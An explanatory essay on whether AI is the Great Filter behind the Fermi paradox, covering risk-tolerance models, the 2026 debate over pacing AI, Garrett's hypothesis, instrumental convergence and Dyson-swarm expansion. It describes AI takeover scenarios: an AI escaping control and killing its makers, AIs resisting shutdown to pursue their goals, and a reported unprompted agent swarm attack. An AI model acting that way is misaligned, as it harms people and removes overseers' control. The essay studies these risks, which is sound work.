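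Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) stated two other limits on their result. It concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike, and it can fail if policy is bad enough. The first limit matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, where the worry is that capability would grow faster than the means of controlling it. On policy, a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich everyone is. Rival states might therefore spend in ways that a planner for the whole planet never would.

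The optimism also depends on safety spending working well and quickly, as another commenter argued in the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses more pessimistic assumptions. In one of its formulas, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, and in another it rises towards a fixed ceiling. Both assumptions are fairly mild, but neither lets the hazard fall while consumption grows, so neither can meet the condition for lasting survival.

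### How much risk would a sensible planner accept?

A civilisation might know the odds exactly and gamble anyway, because it wants other things besides survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Jones asked how large a gamble would be reasonable.

In his first model, AI raises growth to $g = 10\%$ a year and carries a yearly chance $\delta$ of ending humanity. The best choice in this model is to run the AI until a year of life is worth $g/\delta$ years of consumption. For an average American today, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is $40,000, a ratio of about 6. If $\delta$ is 1%, the AI should run until the ratio reaches 10.

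How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, it takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If returns diminish slightly faster (a curvature $\gamma$ of 2, compared with 1 for the logarithm), the AI runs for four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If $\delta$ is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should not switch the AI on under either assumption. Jones says that these values of $\delta$ are "completely made up".

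His second model turns AI into a single step with a one-time risk, and asks how high that risk could be before the planner refused:

| What AI delivers if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

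With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how good wealth can make anyone's life. Longer lives don't lose their value in the same way, so halving the ordinary death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. With infinite consumption and $\gamma$ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them, because so many future people would live longer.

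Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden added the option of waiting in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and in a correction posted in August 2025 he found that a pause is sometimes the best choice. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree and would accept less risk of extinction than he does.

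His planner is reckless by most standards, but if every civilisation took the 40-year gamble, two-thirds would survive, which is far too many to explain why we see none. A filter would need much worse odds, which no informed planner in most of these models would accept. This suggests that the civilisations it destroyed would have to misjudge the danger or be unable to stop one another.

### Does the danger fall once the phase is over?

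Aschenbrenner's curve rests on the hope that humanity lives in a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then drops permanently to a low level. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) doubts this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He argues against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, using a model that Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski had used.

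If each century carries the same risk $r$, and each century survived counts as one unit of value, the expected value of the future is $(1-r)/r$ units. At 20% a century, a figure many pessimists would find reasonable, that is four units, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to five. At 1% a century, removing this century's risk raises the value from 99 to 100. In both cases, making this century perfectly safe adds the value of one century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. Writing on the blog Practical Ethics, Thorstad said that only the time of perils hypothesis can reconcile high risk now with an astronomically valuable future.

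The time of perils has to be short, though, and followed by very little danger. At a risk of 20% a century, half of all civilisations are gone in about three centuries. For the survivors to have an even chance of lasting another two million years, the risk must fall to about 0.0035% a century, nearly 6,000 times lower. Thorstad objects that nobody has given a good reason to expect so steep a fall. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his later work, he rejects the Kuznets curve in particular because he thinks technology rather than consumption drives the danger. If so, a rich society that consumes less but keeps inventing is no safer.

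Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that humanity can't reach the target by fixing one risk after another. It needs a "game-changer", and he looks to space settlement for one. If seven settlements each face a 20% risk a century, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all seven in the same century is about 0.0013%. That is better than the target, provided the survivors resettle the places that were lost. But the risks may not be independent, because distance protects settlements much less well against hostile machines that can travel wherever their makers can than against a virus or a local war. The settlements must also become self-sufficient before a catastrophe destroys the civilisation that supports them.

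Other replies rely on better defences and coordination. Bostrom expects that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. The world government he discusses in his paper on vulnerable worlds is another possibility. Either could make the hazard drop suddenly by changing the conditions that sustain it. But these proposals describe what a safe world would need without estimating how likely anyone is to get there.

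Step risk makes a steep fall in danger easier to explain. If most of the danger lies in building the first superintelligence, it ends once somebody has done so successfully. Thorstad's objection is hard to answer for a continuing risk like nuclear war, because something would have to make that risk decline. For a one-time step, the question is instead whether more dangerous steps will follow.

The answer affects how we could explain why we have detected no other civilisations. If the danger stayed at 20% a century, only one civilisation in a million would be left after about 6,200 years. That could explain the silence even if the transition phase were not especially deadly, since most of the losses would come in the centuries of ordinary life afterwards. If the danger does fall steeply, the phase itself would have to stop nearly every civilisation to explain the silence.

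### The argument over slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

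He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making AI behave as intended. He had seen little point in the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangerous ones.

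Amodei thinks the step risk, $q(t)$, has started to fall quickly with time, because researchers finally have something worth studying. If survival is all that counts, his case for a short delay is easy to make. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, so it only has to cut the step risk by more than that. At 1% a year, a cut of two points would be enough. Doubts about a short delay therefore have to rest on something other than the state risk.

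Rivalry is the obvious obstacle to a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower AI race, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump refused with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some critics took it for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China, which helps explain Beijing's reaction.

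In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed speed limits instead, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Others think this is far too little. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead.

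Lifland's group also estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by two and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are medians from wide ranges, but they are much shorter than a year or two.

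Cutting research budgets has a similar weakness, because a modest cut causes little delay when research inputs are growing fast enough. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI, implies that if the inputs to research double every year, halving the share that goes into research delays any given milestone by less than one year, regardless of how strongly better AI feeds back into the work. A ten-year delay would require cutting that share by a factor of more than a thousand.

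Bostrom's 2026 paper approaches the dispute from the side of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, an average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Going ahead at once then lengthens the average life if

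$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. That allows any risk below 97%.

Bostrom doesn't treat the bare formula as advice. When he assumes that safety improves with time, a delay often becomes worthwhile, though usually of no more than a few years. He expects safety to improve fastest after a superintelligence exists but before anyone releases it, because researchers could then test the real system. He therefore wants developers to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is nearly the reverse of Amodei's plan, which is to gain time before models reach critical levels. Which plan is safer depends on whether anyone could hold back a finished system while rivals were catching up, and on whether the system would be safe to keep in the laboratory.

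Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause might backfire. Development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. The world would also spend longer exposed to whatever dangers existing AI has created. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. A badly designed pause is much more vulnerable to them than a well-designed one.

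The largest disagreement is about how much harm the delay does. A remaining life of 40 years means a personal risk of death of about 2.5% a year, far above any plausible yearly risk of extinction. If Binder's rule uses that figure, with the earlier step risk that starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait falls from 30 years to zero, even though the danger from the machine is the same. Bostrom left the survival of the species for later work, and in a LessWrong reply under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said that he wouldn't defend the interests of existing people as the correct standard, all things considered. By his own summary, a paper he wrote in 2003 showed that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

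## Could AI be what destroys them, and would its makers' end be silent?

Amodei, Lifland and Bostrom disagree about timing, but all three take seriously the chance that a superintelligence kills the people who build it. Garrett (2024), a radio astronomer, suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI has ended almost every technical civilisation in the Galaxy. He gives dates and numbers that others can check. One objection to his idea, which doesn't apply to war or plague, is that machines that killed their makers would still be there afterwards.

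### AI before settlement

Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI early on. He expects each of them, like us, to face dangerous AI before it has settled a second planet. AI depends mostly on data and computation, so it can improve quickly and eventually help to improve itself. Settling another planet takes a great deal of energy, better materials and ways to keep bodies healthy in a harsh environment, and progress on these is slow. He thinks machines could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement away from Earth may take many decades, possibly centuries.

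The order matters because one settlement could fall while the others survived, as in Rendall's case for settling space. Here the survivors could also learn from its mistake. A remote outpost could even serve as a test site for dangerous systems.

Garrett describes two disasters that could strike before then. In one, rival groups hand weapons and defence decisions to AI, the machines escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both people and machines. In the other, a superintelligence concludes that its makers use too much energy and space, and gets rid of them, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus. He doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because a superintelligence would gain little from slow, fragile biological parts that need constant upkeep. Regulation could help, but he expects it to lag behind the technology and some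 states to bend the rules.

A civilisation that dies this way is detectable only for the short time between its first radio transmitters and its last AI project. Garrett puts that at 100 to 200 years. For the Drake equation, he multiplies the rate of star formation by the share of stars with planets and the number of suitable planets in each system, which gives about 0.1 a year. He then takes another 0.1 for the combined chance that life, intelligence and technology follow. The result is

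$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

This amounts to one new civilisation per century. With $L$ between 100 and 200 years, only one or two exist in the Galaxy at any time, and we are one of them.

### Can the radio surveys test this?

The failure of radio searches is consistent with such a short life, as Garrett says, but also with a much longer one. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same formula would give a hundred of them. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the nearest would typically be more than 4,000 light-years away.

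To see how little a survey could say about this, imagine one that checks a million stars, chosen at random from the Galaxy's 250 billion, and never misses a civilisation that is there:

| Average detectable life, L (years) | Civilisations in the Galaxy, N | Expected number in the survey | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.000006 | 99.9994% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |
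| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 4 | 2% |

Someone who gave lifetimes of 150 and 10,000 years even odds would raise the probability of the shorter one to only 50.01% after this perfect survey found nothing. Real surveys are far from perfect, and one that Garrett cites observed just 1,327 nearby stars. He explains that radio leakage like ours would be very hard to detect even from neighbouring stars, and that present telescopes cover so little of the sky at once that they would probably miss a handful of stronger transmitters. A meaningful test would need something close to an all-sky instrument, well beyond what radio astronomers have now. So the surveys are consistent with his estimate of $L$, but they don't favour it over one more than sixty times longer.

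The estimate also depends on the second 0.1, the one for biology. Garrett calls it highly optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true figure were one in a million, $N$ would be $10^{-7}L$, and civilisations would each have to last ten million years for even one to exist at a time. Biology would then be enough to explain the silence without AI.

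Keeping the optimistic figure causes a different problem. $L$ is an average, and a few long-lived civilisations can raise it greatly. If 99 in every 100 last 150 years and one lasts a million years, the average is about 10,000 years. The average stays under 200 years only if no more than about one in 20,000 lasts that long. One new civilisation per century also means ten million in the past billion years, nearly all of them early enough for even Bostrom's slow probes to have crossed the Galaxy by now. Silence is unsurprising only if no more than about one in ten million led to anything visible on that scale.

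That is an extremely demanding version of the universality requirement, and it applies to Garrett's sequence as well as to the disasters he describes. A species with a habitable moon nearby might settle that moon before developing good computers. Another might distrust thinking machines for ten thousand years. As Garrett says, AI could also speed up settlement, since it is likely to be a key tool for solving the engineering problems.

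### The machines that remain

The larger difficulty is that a superintelligence that displaces its makers is itself a technological civilisation. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) used a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence to argue that much of the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. That November, she and Hanson both pointed out that a runaway AI was a poor candidate for it. Hanson wrote in a blog post that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

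*SIA says AI is no big threat*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning. Suppose an AI escapes control and uses everything within reach for its own goals. Even if its makers are dead, the AI has passed the Great Filter, which is whatever keeps the sky empty. If this had happened near enough to us and long ago, our part of the universe would already look rebuilt. So if such an AI lies in our future, we must be roughly the first to reach this point, and the filter must come before our stage.

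*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a longer LessWrong post from 2012, applies this to people who worry about both a filter ahead of us and unfriendly AI (UFAI), a superintelligence whose goals are bad for its makers. Someone confident that the filter lies ahead should doubt that spreading machines are the main danger, because many civilisations would already have met that danger and we would see the machines. Someone confident that spreading machines are the main danger should think the filter lies behind us, because there can't have been many civilisations to build them.

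In the discussion below the post, one commenter asked who had ever claimed that AI was the filter, and another looked for serious defenders and found none. A third, who counted himself among the Singularity Institute's circle, said its members had always thought that hostile AI made the puzzle worse and didn't explain it. (The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did much to make AI risk a subject of study.) He suspected that civilisations are rare for some hidden reason. The idea that AI is the filter did have some support, since Bostrom had included machine intelligence in a list of possible filters in 2008, but Garrett's paper defends it much more fully than anything the commenters found.

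Most of the objection to Garrett's argument is in his own paper. He writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy, however long the journeys took. He also notes that nobody has seen a civilisation using the power of a whole star or galaxy, and takes this as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. But a superintelligence that destroyed its makers wouldn't stop a civilisation of machines from spreading, because even a virus that killed every member of a species would leave its computers running.

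Other candidates for a late filter don't have this problem. An engineered germ that has killed all its hosts has nothing left to infect. A nuclear war ends when the missiles are gone, and a physics experiment that unexpectedly wrecks a planet leaves only the wreckage. None of these would be visible from another star. AI is unusual because it can repair itself, make plans and build rockets after killing its makers.

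An AI can also be detectable for much longer than the species it replaced. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, ran the Drake equation separately for biological and artificial intelligences, drawing each factor at random from a wide range, 100,000 times per run. He made AI harder to reach by adding a step as unlikely as the one from intelligence to interstellar communication. In his base case he also made AI last longer, with a median lifetime of a million years against a thousand for biological civilisations. The two effects roughly cancelled. The median number in the Galaxy was 0.5 for biological civilisations and 0.7 for artificial ones, and 48% of the draws produced a galaxy with at least one detectable AI.

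De Visscher chose those lifetimes, so the simulation can't show that machines last a million years. It does show that $L$ must include the time machines remain detectable after their makers die. If only one AI takeover in a hundred left machines that stayed detectable for a million years, the average would be back at about 10,000 years, even if every biological species died out on Garrett's timescale.

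### Why would a machine spread?

The objection assumes that the machines would seek resources beyond one planet. The usual argument that they would is from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name "instrumental convergence". A machine built to prove theorems could prove more with more computers, which need energy and matter. A machine built to protect a museum could protect it better by controlling whatever might threaten it. Neither machine could do its job if someone switched it off. Energy, matter and continued existence are therefore useful for almost any final goal, and a machine could seek them without ambition or malice.

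De Visscher follows this through for a machine with a kindly purpose. Its makers send it out to find planets and make them habitable. It can do that only while it exists, so it tries to preserve itself, and greater intelligence would help with that, so it tries to become more intelligent. Some stellar explosions are destructive across many light-years, which gives it a reason to place copies of itself very far apart and to do so quickly. (He also thinks that it would use resources too efficiently to leave a visible footprint, but such a machine is a quiet survivor, and nothing has stopped it.)

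Some goals don't reward growth. LessWrong commenters proposed a machine instructed to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the sun lasts. It might stimulate everybody's brain directly, destroy the sun to end its task, and shut down. Another commenter replied that a machine which cared about its probability of success would send out probes, which would take few resources, in case the sun wasn't completely destroyed or aliens restored it. This reply works for a machine that values every small increase in its chance of success, but not for one that stops at 99% or whose makers heavily penalised it for using resources.

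Nobody knows what share of real superintelligences would have goals that favour expansion. Omohundro and Bostrom reason about possible goals in general, but real machines would have the goals their makers' methods produced, which could be an unusual selection. Still, the objection doesn't depend on most machines spreading. If AI had taken over in all ten million civilisations of the past billion years, and one in a thousand of those AIs had spread, there would have been ten thousand expansions in this Galaxy.

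Expansion does have to be physically possible, and one commenter suggested that the smallest set of factories able to sustain itself away from a living planet might be too large to fit in a starship. Machines and everyone else would then have to stay within reach of spare parts from home. AI takeovers would be compatible with an unsettled galaxy, but the filter would be the limit on starships rather than the takeovers. Assuming that the machines are very fast doesn't do much to explain their absence either. If they travelled at almost the speed of light, they would arrive soon after they first became visible, so few observers would ever see them on the way, but it would still be strange that they hadn't reached Earth in the past few billion years.

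### What if the machines fail too?

The idea that AI is the filter can be defended by arguing that the machines don't survive either. Garrett's argument depends on this, and his conclusion mentions disasters that end both the biological civilisation and its artificial successor. But he gives no reason why a superintelligence that had already defeated its makers would then die.

Machines that destroyed their makers might also fail. Several superintelligences might destroy one another, though such a war could leave a winner. A machine might learn to feed itself its own reward signal, care about nothing else and neglect its power supply, though it would still have a reason to protect the signal. Garrett's own argument about settlement also weakens his case here. He says that a civilisation is safer when it has spread over several worlds, and that machines are better suited to space than living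 things are. A superintelligence could therefore gain the protection that its makers never had, and probably sooner than they could have. For the machines to be silent too, they would have to fail before spreading in practically all of ten million cases.

A war fought with AI-controlled weapons is a better explanation, because it can happen before any machine is able to maintain itself. Today's systems need people to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. There may be a period when AI can run an arsenal but not an economy, and a sufficiently destructive war in that period would wipe out both the makers and their machines. Of the disasters in Garrett's paper, only this one plainly ends in the silence he needs.

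Civilisation-ending wars would have to be very common for almost no civilisation to survive. By the constant-hazard formula, a share $e^{-hT}$ of civilisations survive a dangerous period of $T$ years with hazard rate $h$. For only one in ten million to survive, $hT$ has to be about 16. That means roughly a 42% chance of such a war every year if the period lasts 30 years, or about 8% a year if it lasts 200. The risk would have to be at least that high on average on every inhabited planet, including planets with a single government or no fissile material within reach.

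To work as a filter, each war would also have to be final. If survivors rebuilt, their descendants would face the same dangerous period again, with another chance to get through it. If a civilisation has only a 1% chance of surviving the period each time but can recover and try ten times, its chance of making it at least once is almost 10%. War could therefore be a real danger to each civilisation that faced it, yet some would still get through.

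In a variant without a war, an AI kills its makers before it can survive without them. It might be able to design a virus but not to keep the electricity on, so its own computers would fail a few weeks after the last engineer died. Garrett allows that ordinary AI may need biological support but finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. The AI would therefore have to be capable enough to defeat a whole species yet fail to recognise that it depends on them. An AI with a badly chosen goal might kill them regardless, and people might also use such a system to kill everyone. Either could happen somewhere, but makers who build capable machines are also likely to use them to automate mines and factories, so the period in which an AI could kill its makers but not survive without them may be short.

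### Tools that stop when their users die out

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, thinks intelligent species tend to die out because they have too few children, a quieter end than destruction by a hostile machine. He expects any species that builds a civilisation to have few predators, good medicine and some form of contraception. Once it is prosperous, he thinks, its members will do other things instead of raising young. In his main forecast for Earth, fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population steady, and fewer than 10,000 people are left soon after 3000. If fertility settled at 0.6, the population would fall below 10,000 by 2434.

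In Dougan's account, machines take over more and more of the work as the population shrinks, but they don't carry on alone because they never become conscious. They remain tools, and they stop operating when the last person dies because they are no longer needed. Dougan cites the empty sky as evidence that machines never become conscious, arguing that conscious machines would have colonised the universe and we would see them.

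Whether a probe can mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself depends on its abilities and instructions, and it may not need to be conscious, so consciousness seems to be the wrong property to look for. A tool can also keep working after its owner has died. A thermostat goes on heating an empty house until the fuel runs out, and a machine instructed to find more fuel would go on for longer. De Visscher imagines a species sending machines ahead to prepare planets for it, and those machines could continue for millions of years after the expected settlers failed to arrive. A species that knew it was dying out over centuries would have plenty of time and a strong motive to send such a mission.

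Dougan's inference from the sky also works only if civilisations are common. If ours is the first in the Galaxy, there are no older machines to see, conscious or not.

Dougan reports that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility trend. That is a fair reason to expect a long decline, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because averages hide groups that behave differently. If eight million people, about one in a thousand of those now alive, belonged to communities that kept averaging 2.6 children per woman, they would grow a thousandfold in about 32 generations, or just under a thousand years. There would then be eight billion of them, at about the time Dougan's main forecast has the world down to its last ten thousand people. Their descendants would have to keep having families of that size, which is far from certain. But Dougan's argument requires such groups to fail on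 nearly every planet, and he mainly considers whether a whole society might recover when life gets worse.

### Which AI disasters the silence counts against

The empty sky is evidence against civilisations being common and AI regularly replacing them with machines that spread. Suppose someone gives even odds to civilisations being common or rare and, independently, even odds to AI usually leading to spreading machines or to ruin that leaves nothing behind. Each of the four combinations starts at 25%. If silence rules out common civilisations with spreading machines, the other three rise to a third each, and her estimate for spreading machines falls from 50% to 33%.

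New evidence could move her estimate a long way in either direction. If biologists showed that life and intelligence arise easily, she would have to rule out machines that spread and expect silent ruin. If they showed that some early step is almost impossible, she would go back to 50%, because she would then expect an empty sky whatever AI does.

She has no such reason to lower her estimate of disasters that leave nothing visible from other stars. These include a nuclear war that AI escalates, a plague that someone designs with its help, and an AI that kills its makers and later stops working. A superintelligence that replaces its makers and stays at home also belongs here if it builds nothing large enough to see from that distance. The silence makes each of these somewhat more likely relative to a takeover by spreading machines, but she can't use it to rank them against one another.

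The argument also offers little reassurance about AI takeover on Earth. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* allows that intelligent life may almost never arise and that, when it does, it may have only a one in ten chance of getting safely through an intelligence explosion. Nine in ten of the very few civilisations that got that far would then lose control of their machines, and the first of them would see no sign of others in the sky before that happened.

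## How soon would a surviving civilisation become visible?

The case against AI as the filter assumes that machines which spread would be visible by now. Whether they would be depends on how long a survivor, either the makers or their machines, takes to build something outsiders can see. This might take only a few decades around its home star. But observers in another galaxy would see a civilisation that expands fast enough only shortly before it reached them.

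### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what a species would need in order to surround its star with solar collectors and send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task people can do. They consider self-copying machines and AI plausible within a few thousand years.

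Their project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power automatic mines that throw rock into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors made of mirrors and heat engines. Each collector follows its own orbit around the Sun, and together they form a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

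Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes to lifting rock, half the rock is usable, and turning rock into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four.

A rough calculation shows why collectors could surround the Sun so quickly. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts. A thirtieth of that power can lift about five million tonnes of rock in five years, and half of the rock makes some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six successive increases by that factor are enough to surround the Sun. Even if each took fifty years instead of five, the process would take only three centuries. The Sun gives off enough energy in 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity,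 so energy isn't the obstacle either.

A civilisation could also reach that scale through ordinary growth. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and at 1% growth a year it would match the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. That is still very short compared with the billions of years in which other civilisations could have started. The 31-year schedule relies on a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, which nobody has built. If such a factory always needed parts from a larger economy, a square kilometre of panels would not be enough to start the process.

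### Why a Dyson swarm glows

Like a planet, a swarm turns almost all the energy it uses into heat, so it warms until it radiates as much power as it absorbs.

Take a complete shell of radius $R$ around a star of luminosity $L$. If it absorbs all the starlight and radiates perfectly, but only outwards, the balance is

$$L = 4\pi R^2\sigma T^4 \quad\text{so}\quad T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi R^2\sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

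where $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates a body's temperature to the power it radiates. For the Sun, $L$ is $3.83\times10^{26}$ watts. At the Earth's distance, each square metre of the shell has to radiate 1,361 watts, and the temperature comes to 394 K, or 121°C. The wavelength at which a warm body shines most strongly is 2,898 micrometres divided by its temperature in kelvins, so here it is about 7.4 micrometres. The Sun's own light peaks at about 0.5. From far away, the star would fade in visible light while an infrared source of the same total power took its place.

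A larger shell would be cooler. The temperature would be about 630 K at Mercury's distance and about 50 K at sixty times the Earth's distance, where the emission would peak near 57 micrometres. But the total power is the same at any size, which is why astronomers look for swarms in infrared surveys. The shell doesn't need to be complete. A swarm that catches 1% of the starlight gives off 1% of the star's power as heat, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule it would grow to full size within about five years.

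### Six hours of sunlight

Once the swarm exists, launching probes to other galaxies takes little of its output. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They don't think this unreasonable, because an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a 1980 design that relied on much more conventional engineering.

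Magnetic guns near the Sun would accelerate the probes, and each probe would carry a rocket only for stopping. The next table shows how long the guns would need the swarm's entire output, assuming two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest.

| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with a 30-gram machine | Launch time with a 500-tonne machine |
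|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

(The masses are for probes that carry the 30-gram machine.)

Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest assumptions. They suppose that a fission rocket gets 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. If it got only 50%, the probe would have to weigh about a hundred times as much, by their rocket equation. The launches would then take a couple of days instead of half an hour, which makes little difference.

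Dust could have a much larger effect. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, and the number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of such grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes are enough for the most distant galaxies. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, it would take $31^{10}$, or about 800 trillion. Dust is much less of a problem for slower probes, but the calculation also assumes that every probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe as dense as uranium would then be about 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would hit more dust, so it would need shielding or many more copies.

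If the scheme works, it greatly widens the Fermi paradox. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If those galaxies resemble ours, a late filter has to be millions of times stricter than one that only explains why we see no other civilisations in the Milky Way. It also has to act quickly, because Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could go from acquiring its dangerous technologies to launching its last probe in a few decades.

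### How fast expansion hides itself

Light from the start of an expansion takes $d/c$ to reach an observer at distance $d$, and probes travelling at speed $v$ take $d/v$. The observer's notice is the difference:

$$\Delta t = d\left(\frac{1}{v}-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

A front that starts a million light-years away and moves at half the speed of light takes two million years to arrive. Light from its start takes one million years, so the observer has a million years' notice. At 99% of light speed, the notice falls to about 10,000 years.

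Observers are unlikely to see a fast expansion before it reaches them. A time $t$ after the expansion begins, its light has filled a sphere of radius $ct$, and its probes, travelling at speed $v$, have filled a smaller sphere of radius $vt$. Only observers between the two can see the expansion coming. That region is a fraction $1-(v/c)^3$ of the volume the light has reached, which is small when $v$ is close to $c$.

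| Speed of the front (share of light speed) | Notice at a million light-years | Share of the lit region not yet reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 million years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 million years | 87.5% |
| 80% | 250,000 years | 49% |
| 99% | 10,000 years | 3% |

Observers get even less notice if the settlers take a long time to build anything visible from a distance. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) distinguished the thin front of probes, which distant observers could not see, from the swarms and other engineering that follow after a delay $T$. If the same delay applies in the civilisation's home system, it shortens the notice by $T$. With a delay of ten million years, observers a million light-years away would meet the probes before seeing any sign of them, even if the front moved at only half the speed of light.

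### Olson's expanding bubbles

Olson, a physicist, noticed that civilisations spreading from random points have the same geometry as bubbles in boiling water, for which cosmologists already had equations. (They use them for changes of state in the early universe.) He assumed that expanding civilisations appear at a rate $f(t)$ per unit of volume and spread in all directions at one speed. An AI that escaped its makers' control and kept expanding would count as well. Let $V(s,t)$ be the volume that a civilisation born at time $s$ has filled by time $t$. The average number of fronts that would have swept over a random point by now is

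$$m(t) = \int_0^t f(s)\,V(s,t)\,ds$$

and the chance that none has is $g(t) = e^{-m(t)}$, which is also the share of the universe still untouched.

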